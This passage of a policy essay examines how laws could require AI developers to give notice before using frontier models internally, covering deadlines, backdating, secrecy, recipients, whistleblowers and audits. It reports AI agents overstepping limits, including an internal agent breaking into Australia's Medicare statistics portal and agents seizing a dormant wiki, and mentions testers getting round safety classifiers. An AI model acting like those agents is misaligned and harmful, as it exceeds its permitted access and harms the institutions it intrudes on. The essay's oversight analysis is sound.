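If reviewers find a problem, they normally try to settle it with the company first, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. FDA's *IND Application Procedures Clinical Hold* says the agency can then order a hold by telephone. When the FDA was writing these rules, some companies wanted more protection, and one commenter proposed that a hold should not take effect until the company had exhausted its appeals, except where the safety and rights of patients were at stake. The agency defended its procedures in *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*, arguing that reviewers have little time to decide.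 The companies had a fair point, since a mistaken hold can be expensive, but an appeal that outlasted the 30 days would have made the power nearly useless.

A waiting period for AI would need an official who can evaluate the notice and act on it. The FDA has doctors and chemists who read the applications, and it can stop a trial. An official with no technical staff and no power to object could do little during the wait except perhaps ask questions, and a week would probably be enough for that. A company might also later describe 30 days of official silence as approval, so the law should state that it isn't.

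AI models also change faster than drugs do. If a company retrained a model every week and each version had to wait 30 days, four newer versions would exist before staff could use the first. Kwon and Casper warn that a poorly defined line between research and deployment could burden legitimate research, and a wait would add to that burden. Under FDA rules, a company can significantly change a trial that has already begun without another 30-day wait. An AI law could likewise impose the wait once, at first use, and let later updates take effect on filing. Large expansions, such as letting the model start training runs, would still need another wait. Otherwise a company could file for a modest use and expand it as soon as the first wait ended.

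### The chance that a summary comes too late

Periodic summaries are convenient because no one has to identify when use began, but they can miss the whole period in which a model is secret.

Suppose summaries fall due exactly every 91 days, and a company uses a model internally for 42 days before announcing it. If use begins 49 or more days after the last summary, the next one falls due within the 42 days. If use begins on any of the 49 earlier days, the announcement comes first. So for a random start date, the chance that no summary falls due before the announcement is 49/91, or about 54%. In general, if summaries are T days apart and the secret period lasts d days, the chance is 1 − d/T when d is less than T, and zero otherwise.

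This calculation assumes that every start date is equally likely, that the company files on the day the summary is due, and that the summary covers everything up to that day. The 42 days come from a single model. A summary is more likely to fall due before release if the company keeps the model secret for longer. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and at least one summary would have fallen due in that time.

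The other assumptions mostly overstate how often a summary would cover the use before the announcement. A company that knows its own schedule could start using a model the day after it files, and then no summary would come before the announcement. Assessments also take time to write. If each summary covered only use that began at least 14 days earlier, the effective window would shrink from 42 days to 28, and the chance of missing it would rise to 63/91, or 69%. If a company filed every six months, which California might accept as reasonable, the chance of missing a 42-day period would be 77%.

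At least one monthly summary would always fall within a 42-day period, but officials would receive twelve a year from each company, many reporting little change. The standard from Maheshwari and colleagues avoids this tradeoff by supplementing quarterly reports with another when a riskier model enters internal use.

### Why a company might file late

Some late filings would result from carelessness, and others from use that grew gradually. If a team already relies on a model in May and a lawyer asks only in June whether anyone has filed, the company has to explain the delay as well as the model, and the delay becomes harder to explain each week. The company would then be tempted to report that use began in June.

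An unclear trigger also gives a company a defensible reason not to file. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki that spring, and that company officials had known and chosen not to disclose it. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* quotes the company's position that the episode did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. OpenAI said it would develop criteria for such cases. Its judgement may have been sincere, but only OpenAI was in a position to decide whether the episode counted.

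The worst kind of late filing makes an unapproved decision look approved. Suppose a research team gives a model access to the company's training code without asking anyone, and the model damages it. An executive then signs a notice authorising the access and dates it to the month before. Anyone reading the file later would think the access had been approved in advance. US law forbids retroactive approval of covert action because of President Reagan's finding of December 1985, which he signed after the missile shipment to Iran.

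### OpenAI's late warning about Medicare

A case from 2026 shows how a delay builds up, although it concerned notice of an incident rather than of internal use. Early on June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, it broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

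Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages that the government released in November to reconstruct what happened after the breach. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, after a review of old training and evaluation runs. On September 10, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* uses the American date for the breach, June 18. The gap between the breach and the email is 83 days if both are dated in Australian time.

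For the first 54 of those days, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done, so no deadline that starts at discovery would have helped. It then knew for at least 29 more days without telling the Australians. A 72-hour limit like New York's, counted from August 12, would have expired on August 15, and a 15-day limit like California's on August 27.

At a parliamentary hearing on October 6, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He now thought it better to inform people "even with partial information", as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported. Wanting the facts first was reasonable, since a mistaken warning wastes people's time and embarrasses the sender, but waiting prolonged a security risk. The email described a flaw that let anyone run instructions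 on the server without a password. Services Australia confirmed the flaw five days after OpenAI sent the email and took the portal offline that evening. Until then, another intruder could have used the flaw.

The government also lost time because staff checked the inbox once a day. The email sat there for almost 36 hours, and the Prime Minister's office did not hear of the breach until September 19. Kwon said people at OpenAI had treated the matter as technical and looked for technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. A filing deadline therefore needs a designated address that somebody watches and an automatic receipt showing when the filing arrived.

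OpenAI has since become faster at giving notice. Kwon told the hearing that it had alerted the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, which he credited to live monitoring of models during tests. On September 16 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for disclosing cases in which a model departs from its instructions or safety limits. Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents* lists publication targets of six business days for a case that is ready and 12 for one that needs a little investigation, but no fixed limit for complex cases. Cases that affect outsiders, as the Medicare one did, would go on this "slow track", where OpenAI promises an initial notice as soon as possible.

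A company has a weaker excuse for missing a deadline for notice of use. OpenAI could have given notice of the model itself before anything went wrong, as it could have in the case of the Hugging Face break-in. That notice would not have mentioned Medicare, though, and a US filing might never have reached Australia.

### How to make a late notice harder to disguise

The simplest defence against backdating is for the recipient to record when each notice arrives, as the FDA does. Under the U.S. Code, the President keeps the record of when each member of Congress received a restricted finding. This is better than no record, but it leaves the log with the person who might want to change it. Even a government receipt proves only the day a notice arrived and is no evidence of when use of the model began.

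The law could also remove the benefit of filing late by making a notice cover only use after its filing date. Any earlier use would remain a violation, however well the company described it. Officials would still want late notices, because they need to know what happened. The law could also require a developer to explain in writing why it filed late, as a President must when he gives Congress no prior notice of a covert action.

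Some uses will be too urgent to wait for a notice, such as when hackers are inside a developer's network and an unreleased model can find the security hole faster than staff can. A narrow exception, like the 48-hour rule for oral decisions on covert action, would let the company start at once, provided it recorded the decision at the time and filed the notice within two days. Since a notice is only a page or two long, very few emergencies should need the exception, and a rival's product launch shouldn't count as an emergency. The notice must give enough detail for an official to judge afterwards whether the emergency was real.

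The record made at the time is the most useful evidence inside the company. It might be a signed memo, a message approving access, or an automatic log entry. Logs are generally better than memos because nobody has to remember to write them and they leave less room for careful wording. A log can prove who gave the model access and when, as long as nobody could edit it later, but it rarely shows what the chief executive understood.

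A company can use a cryptographic fingerprint to prove that such a record existed by a certain date without showing the record to anyone. A widely used formula called SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a 64-character fingerprint. Changing a single comma produces a different fingerprint, and no one has found two files that produce the same one. The company sends only the fingerprint to an outside service, which adds the time and signs the result. When the company later hands over the record, anyone can run the formula on it and check that the fingerprints match.

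Neither the company nor officials need to trust the service completely. In 1995, Surety, an American time-stamping company, began combining the fingerprints of its customers' documents into a single string and printing it each week in the *New York Times*. A forger who wanted to backdate a document would have to alter old copies of the newspaper in libraries around the world.

Whoever files a short form should add a long random number to the document before fingerprinting it, so that outsiders can't work out its contents by guessing. Without that number, an outsider who knew the wording of a notice and lacked only the start date and the number of staff might have just 730,000 versions to try (365 dates × 2,000 staff counts). An ordinary computer could quickly fingerprint them all and see which one matched.

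A time stamp proves only that a text existed by a certain moment. The text may be false, the person named in it may never have read it, and staff may already have been using the model for months. A dishonest company could stamp two contradictory notices and later produce whichever suited it. Officials could prevent that by requiring the company to send them every fingerprint with a serial number, and by asking for all the matching documents in an investigation. But officials can't learn anything about the model from a fingerprint, so it can't replace the notice. If the company files the full notice, the government's receipt already fixes the date. Fingerprints would be most useful for papers the company keeps, such as drafts, test results and the record of an emergency decision.

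### Lighter treatment for a company that owns up

A company that finds it has missed a deadline needs a reason to report it. The obvious one is a smaller penalty for coming forward before officials ask, but it is hard to decide how much smaller the penalty should be.

Suppose a late filer has a one-in-ten chance of being caught and would then be fined $10 million. Silence costs it $1 million on average, so a company that cares only about money will confess only if the fine for confessing is below $1 million. But if two months of secrecy were worth $3 million to the company, it could file late on purpose, confess, pay that fine, and keep most of the gain. No fine for confessing would therefore both encourage confession and discourage planned lateness. If officials caught half of all late filers, silence would cost $5 million on average, and any fine for confessing between $3 million and $5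 million would do both.

These figures are invented, and companies also worry about their reputations and their staff. Still, the calculation suggests that leniency cannot make up for poor detection. A law could limit the damage by offering the discount only once and refusing it to a company that had falsified a date. Even a company that confesses may admit to only part of its lateness.

Australia may soon test a related idea. In November 2026 its government accepted the 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare incident. Companies that report on time will probably get some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. This would encourage companies to report on time, but it would give a company that had already missed the deadline no new reason to report.

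The details are unsettled. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described reporting as mandatory, and legislation is expected in 2027, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. But the recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with time limits. A new regulator could penalise companies that do not "rapidly" notify the government of cybersecurity incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Unless the legislation defines "rapidly", it will be as open to argument as "a timely fashion" in the covert action law.

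## Who would read the notice, and whether it could stay secret

Under covert action law, findings go to members of Congress who may read them but not repeat them. An AI law could treat notices the same way, or it could require companies to send them to a federal or state official or to publish them. A company will write less in a notice if more people will read it, but a single reader could ignore or misuse it.

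### Why a company might write more in private

Northgate's invented notice gives the number of people who can copy Heron's weights, the gap in its internet filter and its monitor's failure rate. An official needs these facts to judge the risk. Publishing the whole notice would make Heron more dangerous, because a thief would be just as interested in those facts. A rival would also learn that Northgate had a model it did not plan to sell.

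Charnock and colleagues distinguish alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards, which catch a model or a user breaking the rules. A company can usually describe its alignment training without exposing a particular weakness, but describing its monitoring may show an attacker how to avoid it.

Confidential access has already helped AI companies strengthen their safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that detect forbidden requests and answers. The testers found several ways around them, such as hiding a request in a cipher, and the companies used the results to strengthen the filters. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. The companies might not have agreed to this testing if the testers had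 been required to publish everything immediately. However, an official reading a two-page notice would not have the direct access to the systems that these testers had.

Charnock and colleagues also cite a warning from METR that companies may examine their own practices less closely if they have to publish what they find. A private filing can still leak, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), a paper on monitoring AI chips, warns that sharing data with a government agency may make this more likely. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned, generally favours public transparency but accepts that disclosure only to an agency or a credible auditor is sometimes appropriate.

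Even if a notice is secret, someone outside the company knows about the model. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain AI, warns that a company could otherwise train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. An executive who planned to misuse a private model would also know that an outsider could ask about it.

### What secrecy costs

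Suppose an official reads Northgate's May update and thinks Heron should not start training runs without human approval. She can ask the company to require that approval. If it refuses, she cannot explain her concern to legislators, reporters or most outside experts, a problem the Gang of Eight has had for decades. After an accident, Northgate could truthfully say that the government knew. A confidential notice can therefore shift some of the blame to an official who had no power to make the company change.

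Charnock and colleagues expect public disclosure to make developers compete for a reputation for careful internal use. Confidential notices would not have this effect, because the public would not see developers' practices. They would also leave possible victims unwarned. Hugging Face most needed a warning about OpenAI's research prototype, and a confidential notice to government would not have given it one.

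### The April briefings

In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*, they discussed their new hacking-capable models, the danger to critical infrastructure, and a White House memo that accused China of copying American models on an industrial scale. OpenAI said it had briefed several other committees and the White House that week, and Anthropic said it briefed congressional staff regularly.

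So companies are willing to discuss sensitive models with Congress, and Congress can receive the information. But no law required these meetings, and the companies could decide what to say. Anthropic had already announced Claude Mythos Preview by then, so the briefing was no substitute for notice before internal use.

The same week, committee members attended another briefing, on "jailbroken" models, which people have manipulated into ignoring their safety rules. They saw how someone could use such a model to carry out a school shooting or a bombing. Afterwards, Representative August Pfluger told reporters it was "very scary" and called for guardrails, and Representative Andy Ogles said Congress was "light years behind". After the classified briefings, an unnamed aide gave Axios a short outline. A school shooting is easier to talk about than a software flaw, which may partly explain the difference.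 Still, only the members who could describe what they had seen could use it to argue for new rules.

Axios quotes no criticism of the classified briefings themselves, but they evidently did not keep Congress informed for long. On August 3, Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) released a letter in which five senators complained about the administration's opaque decisions on access to AI models, including its June suspension of two of Anthropic's. They wrote that the executive branch must keep Congress "fully apprised" when it uses powers Congress has given it, and asked for an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary. One of the five was Mark Warner, who apparently did not have the answers even though he is the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee and so a member of the Gang of Eight.

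### The White House's unpublished framework

On June 2, 2026, President Trump ordered officials to write a voluntary framework for testing frontier models before release. Developers may give the government a model up to 30 days before launch. Officials discussed the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft on August 4, but the White House had no plans to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The White House also would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

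Some of the framework's contents have leaked. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that it covers closed-source models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, but defines neither term clearly. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, and the tests may be classified.

Officials would learn little about internal use from the framework. They reportedly asked for models as close to launch as possible, so a company could use a model internally for months before submitting it, and would never have to submit one it did not intend to release. The framework would reportedly restrict internal use during the review, however, by requiring the company to keep the model in a high-security environment, log access in detail and limit its own employees' access.

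Critics with very different politics objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable AI rules, said that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the process a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Smaller developers feared that customers would prefer models that looked government-approved. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a left-right coalition asked for the framework to be published, and that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview.

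The White House may have had a good reason for secrecy, although Forlini found the reason unclear. A developer that knew the exact thresholds could design a model to stay just below them. That risk would justify withholding some of the tests, but hardly the whole framework.

Most of these complaints are about secret rules. A law requiring notices would avoid them, because anyone could read who had to file and what to include. Another complaint would still apply, which is that neither the government nor the companies have to publish a review's results or even say whether a company took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, from September. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that the company had submitted its Astra model and called the review "productive", but the public had no way to check. The Federation of American Scientists'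 *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued in October that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" instead of verifiable evidence.

The government has since become less open in one respect. The Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) assesses the safety of new models. By November it had stopped publishing its research, had no permanent director, and had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Critics feared officials might alter or suppress its findings to please the industry. Others hoped being closer to the President would bring the centre more influence and money.

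A separate voluntary accord between the White House and six companies has produced public deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists target dates of December 31, 2026 for hiring external auditors and January 31, 2027 for a review by an independent committee of each company's board. The White House statement that CNA quotes includes no promise that officials or the public will see the auditors' findings.

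### Five possible readers

The table compares five possible recipients of a notice. The entries for the Commerce official and the verifier assume that Congress passes the FRONTIER Act. The cleared body does not exist.

| Recipient | Independence | Technical skill | Security | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State emergency office | Outside the President's control; answers to a governor | Mostly disaster response | Restricted access; limited experience with classified files | Can pass on some information; cannot stop internal use |
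| Commerce Department official | Answers to the President | Can draw on CAISSI | Can handle classified files | The Secretary of Commerce could suspend internal use |
| Congressional committee | The President cannot dismiss members; both parties take part | Few specialists | Secure rooms, but many potential readers | Hearings, subpoenas and new laws; no direct power to stop a company |
| Small cleared body | Depends on who appoints and dismisses its members | Depends on its staff | Few readers | Only what its founding law allows |
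| Independent verifier | Outside government, but the developer hires it | Probably the highest | Can read sensitive records at the company | Can report problems and refer them to officials |

Technical skill matters because even a truthful notice may be hard to interpret. *The Closing Window* notes that benchmarks often miss important abilities and that scores are hard to convert into a level of risk. CAISSI has staff who do this work, but its budget is only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Congress would need its own experts to question the executive branch's conclusions. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, which summarises a report on how small groups could use AI to seize power, recommends building technical capacity in both branches.

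A small body with security clearances would most resemble the readers of a finding. The closest existing model is probably the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews secret counterterrorism programmes. It has five seats, and no more than three members may belong to the same party. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving too few for it to function fully. The President could not remove members if congressional leaders appointed and dismissed them, but the Constitution would then bar the body from enforcing the law. It could still read notices, ask questions and warn Congress.

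Stix and colleagues suggest a board that would decide whether a company may use a model internally. Its members could be outside experts appointed by the company or, once models seriously concern national security, government officials. They concede that such a board is weak if others can overrule or disband it, and cite what happened to OpenAI's previous board.

A verifier could find out the most. The U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act would give verifiers access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and require them to report at least every six months. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already voluntarily given METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint assessment. But a verifier whose largest client is the company it examines has a reason to go easy on it. The bill would require licences and conflict-of-interest rules,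 and the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, would report each year on the verifiers' independence.

It would make sense for a verifier to check the facts and a Commerce official to act on them. A congressional committee or cleared body would receive the short notice at the same time, so that it could tell if the official did nothing.

### Keeping the files secret

California restricts its summaries to people who need to know, and the FRONTIER Act would copy that limit. The limit prevents casual reading, but the official who decides who needs to know could exclude a colleague who asks awkward questions. The law should name the offices that always have access and require a record of everyone who opens a file.

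Public-records exemptions are a separate protection that stops a reporter or competitor from obtaining a notice just by asking for it. The FRONTIER Act expressly exempts verifiers' reports from the federal Freedom of Information Act, but only material submitted under the section on verification is covered. The internal-use summaries come under a different section, which has no such exemption. To withhold them, officials would have to rely on the general exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The Supreme Court interpreted that exemption broadly in 2019, so most summaries would probably stay private, but a company might write more freely if the bill expressly exempted the summaries.

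Exempting the notices from public disclosure would not protect them from hackers. Until 2023, American chemical plants had to send the government their security plans and assessments of their own weaknesses. In January 2024, hackers broke into the online system that held these files. The agency in charge, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), found no evidence that they had taken any data, but warned companies that they might have had access to it. A collection of notices from every frontier developer would be at least as attractive to hackers. Some of the intruders might be AI agents, like the one that got into Australia's Medicare portal.

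Officials could reduce this risk by collecting less. The notice could give the model's name, purpose, access and main dangers, and cleared readers could inspect the monitoring details at the company. The company would file a cryptographic fingerprint of those details so that it could not change them later without detection. But the company would then control how readers inspected the details. The FRONTIER Act shows how this might go wrong, because it would let developers restrict note-taking and copying by the auditors who check their compliance each year. Critics make the same complaint about Gang of Eight briefings.

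### Officials who want the model for themselves

A notice would tell a small group of officials that a powerful model exists, what it can do and who controls it. If those officials all worked for the President, they might try to take the model or use it rather than make it safer. For instance, they could want it to spy on opponents or to hack a foreign government without telling Congress. Because the notice would be secret, hardly anyone else would know the model existed.

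*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) predicts that US officials may seek more control over AI as they learn more about its importance for national security. It suggests that the Defense Production Act might let the President compel companies to accept government contracts. If those contracts took up most of the available computing power, private developers could no longer train frontier models, even if the government had not nationalised them.

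Officials could gain exclusive access to a powerful AI model without using force or even having bad intentions. The LessWrong post *the coup that arrived early* quotes the Forethought report's warning that company heads or officials "could demand exclusive access to cutting-edge capabilities on security or productivity grounds". A request to restrict a dangerous model to a few trusted officials would sound responsible. Once officials had the model, using it could also remove an old safeguard. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* argues that if AI systems replace government staff, there may be nobody left to refuse or delay an unlawful order.

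Officials could demand a model without a notice. They already know which companies develop frontier models, and companies brief them voluntarily. But they may not know about a model that a company has never announced until they receive a notice. The June suspension also showed that the executive branch was willing to act quickly against a developer on grounds it did not disclose.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the President and federal agencies could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's emergency orders, and the Secretary of Commerce would have to send each order to Congress within three days. This safeguard is partial because it covers orders to limit what a company does with a model. It would not clearly stop an official from demanding a copy for the government's own use.

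This objection is strong enough to rule out notifying only the executive branch, but current practice leans toward doing so. In October 2026, three federal agencies, all in the executive branch, issued voluntary guidance for handling AI agents that bypass their operators' controls. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists notifying government among the recommended steps.

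### More than one reader

Sending the notice to several independent readers makes it harder for any of them to bury or exploit it, but it also makes a leak more likely. Suppose each reader has a 2% chance of leaking a notice and a 20% chance of being unwilling to object to an abuse. With three readers, the chance of at least one leak rises to about 6% (1 − 0.98^3), while the chance that nobody objects falls to 0.8% (0.2^3). With 50 readers, the chance of a leak is about 64%, and there is almost no further gain in oversight.

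These percentages are invented, and the calculation assumes that readers act independently. Three officials who owe their jobs to the President might stay silent together. Readers with different reasons to speak would be better, such as a Commerce official, a senior member of Congress from the opposing party and a state attorney general. The FRONTIER Act's option for every state attorney general to receive copies would provide readers outside Washington, but possibly far more than needed.

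Having several readers does not help if they all stay silent, so they also need a lawful way to take a concern further. The FRONTIER Act would require a verifier to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. This would work well if a company was hiding a danger from the government, but not if the Secretary was part of the problem. A better rule would let any authorised reader take the notice to a named congressional committee and protect them from punishment for doing so.

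Congress already has procedures for making secrets public. Under a 1976 Senate resolution, the Intelligence Committee can vote to release classified information, and the full Senate can decide if the President objects. The House has a similar rule. In 2018 the Republican majority on the House Intelligence Committee used it to release a memo criticising the FBI's surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser. Democrats called the memo misleading, and their reply came out three weeks later. A party could use an AI company's notice just as selectively, so a decision to publish should require votes from both parties.

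A member of Congress can also reveal secrets without permission. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting and put them in the public record. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution protected him from prosecution for doing so. A company might see that protection as a reason not to trust Congress with its secrets, but it is also the best assurance that a President could not silence everyone who read the notice.

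### What to publish, and when

Many secrets need to be kept only for a while. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a company could tell regulators immediately how an internal model is related to its public ones, and tell everyone else after a short delay. Northgate could reveal the two code-sharing sites once it had blocked them, but it may need to keep a weakness in its monitor secret for longer, because the weakness might also affect its next model.

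The FRONTIER Act's rule for confidential deployments delays publication until an open release. If notices followed that rule, the public would never learn about a model that the company kept for itself. A fixed date would work better. The notice might become public after a year, with redactions, unless a reader outside the company agreed in writing to extend the delay.

The government can publish total figures sooner. The Under Secretary's annual report under the FRONTIER Act would cover only safety incidents, and California's law has the same gap. The report could also give the number of notices, how many were late, how often officials asked for more information and how many companies refused. These figures would show whether anyone was reading the notices.

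With so few developers, even a published total can reveal something about individual companies' filings. If three companies together filed nine notices and one of them filed four, that company would know that the other two had filed five between them. If only two companies filed, each could work out the other's number exactly. A public count is worth this small loss of secrecy. Breaking the total down by type of model would reveal much more, because a company that saw one notice for "automated AI research" and had not filed it could probably guess who had.

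## How a missing or false notice would be discovered

Officials who never received a notice would not know which model to ask about. Kwon and Casper trace this problem to authority, which a regulator normally establishes over an activity before it demands information. Its authority over an internal model depends on facts such as how much computing went into training and what staff use the model for, but it cannot demand those facts until it has established its authority.

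The problem is worse for models than for companies. Few companies can afford to train frontier models, and New York's registration rule will give officials their names. The U.S. House's FRONTIER Act would go further and make a list of registered developers public. An official who knows the company can ask for a list of every frontier model its staff can use, even if she doesn't know the models' names, but she still needs a way to check whether the list is complete.

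### Missing, late and misleading notices

To prove that a company failed to file, officials need evidence that a covered model exists and that staff used it. To prove that it filed late, they also need a date. Proving that a notice was misleading is hardest, because officials must find out what the company knew when it filed. The table shows how much each source of evidence would help.

| Source | No notice | Late notice | Misleading notice |
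|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | Strong if many people use the model | Can roughly date first use | Strong if they ran the tests |
| Annual auditor | Useful if the audit starts from usage records | Useful if old logs survive | Limited |
| Independent verifier | Strong | Strong | Strong, with access to original results |
| Access and training logs | Strong once someone examines them | Strongest | Show what the model could access, but not what executives believed |
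| Computing and power use | May reveal a large training run | Weak | Very weak |
| Public incidents | Only if something leaks or goes wrong | Occasionally useful | May contradict claims about safeguards |

### What employees can report

Suppose each of the 640 staff who can use Northgate's hypothetical model, Heron, has a 0.5% chance of reporting a missing notice in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them reports it is about 96% (1 − 0.995^640). If only 12 people know about the model, the chance is about 6%. The 0.5% is a guess, but the comparison suggests that employees are a much better safeguard when a company fails to report a widely used tool than when a few executives keep a model to themselves.

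Employees would also need to know that the notice was missing. An engineer who uses Heron every day cannot tell whether Northgate has filed a confidential notice about it. The law could easily solve this by requiring the company to display the government's receipt number and filing date wherever staff log in to the model.

California gives its strongest protection to a small group of employees, those SB 53 describes as "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". According to Kodama and Chen, a developer may not punish these employees for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act. They may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. Large developers must also give them an anonymous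 internal channel and update them every month on any investigation. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

An engineer outside the risk team has to rely on California's general labour law, which protects any employee in the state who has reasonable cause to believe that the employer has broken a state or federal law and reports it to a government agency. This would cover an engineer who reported a missing summary, though it would not clearly cover one who reported a frightening but lawful model.

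A duty to file notices would therefore protect more people, because using a model without filing would become a violation that any employee in California could report. This would partly solve a problem that *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

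The letter also complained about confidentiality agreements. Daniel Kokotajlo, a signatory, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, which backed down after press coverage. Even where the law forbids retaliation, employees may struggle to prove it. Sayidali and colleagues cite a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies.

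Protection elsewhere is uneven. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but New York's general labour law protects employees, former employees and contractors who report a violation or a substantial and specific danger to the public. In Europe, signatories of the Code of Practice promise not to retaliate against people who report systemic risks to the authorities. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblowing directive has given enforceable protection to employees whose contracts fall under EU law.

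### The federal whistleblower bills

No federal law yet protects AI whistleblowers specifically. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bipartisan *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, a broader group than the risk staff covered by SB 53. It would protect them when they report violations of federal AI law, a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger, or security weaknesses that might let someone steal AI technology. A missing federal notice would probably count as a violation, but a missing California summary might not.

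The bill has support but has moved slowly. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that in June 2025, twenty-two groups urged the chairman of the Senate's health and labour committee, which has jurisdiction over the bill, to back it. Grassley tried in late September 2026 to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. It was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

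The draft that became the FRONTIER Act included whistleblower protections when Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released it in June, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. The July text has none. Obernolte also co-sponsors the whistleblower bill, so he may expect that bill to provide the protections, but Congress could easily pass one without the other. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public confidentially report a safety incident to the Under Secretary, who could choose whether to review it. An employee could use this channel, but not to report a missing summary, and the bill would not protect her if her employer found out.

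Whistleblower laws also need clear definitions. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, points out that the proposal would protect reports of "severe risks" without defining the term. An employee who reported such a risk could lose her job if a court later read the term more narrowly than she had. Reporting a missing notice would be safer, because whether the company filed it is a question of fact.

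### Annual audits and six-monthly assessments

The FRONTIER Act would require every large developer to hire an outside auditor each year. The auditor would check whether the company had followed its own safety framework, describe any material deviations, and assess its internal controls, including whether senior staff had enough authority to carry out the framework. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment could not depend on the result.

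Khan objects to a similar audit in OpenAI's proposal because it tests whether the company follows its framework, not whether its reports are complete. The objection mostly applies to the FRONTIER Act too. But the framework must explain how the company decides whether to use each model internally, so an auditor would have good reason to ask for the record of each decision and could notice a model the company had never reported.

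An auditor who only checked the models on a company's list would never find one missing from it. Financial auditors look for missing entries by working from receipts and delivery records back to the accounts. Similarly, an AI auditor could pick jobs at random from the records of a company's computing cluster, ask which model ran each one, and look for that model among the notices. If an unreported model ran 2% of the jobs, a sample of 60 would have about a 70% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.98^60), and a sample of 150 would have about a 95% chance.

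The bill adds an assessment by a licensed independent verifier for the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. The assessment expressly covers catastrophic risks from internal use. The verifier would judge whether the company's safeguards were adequate as well as whether it had followed its own rules.

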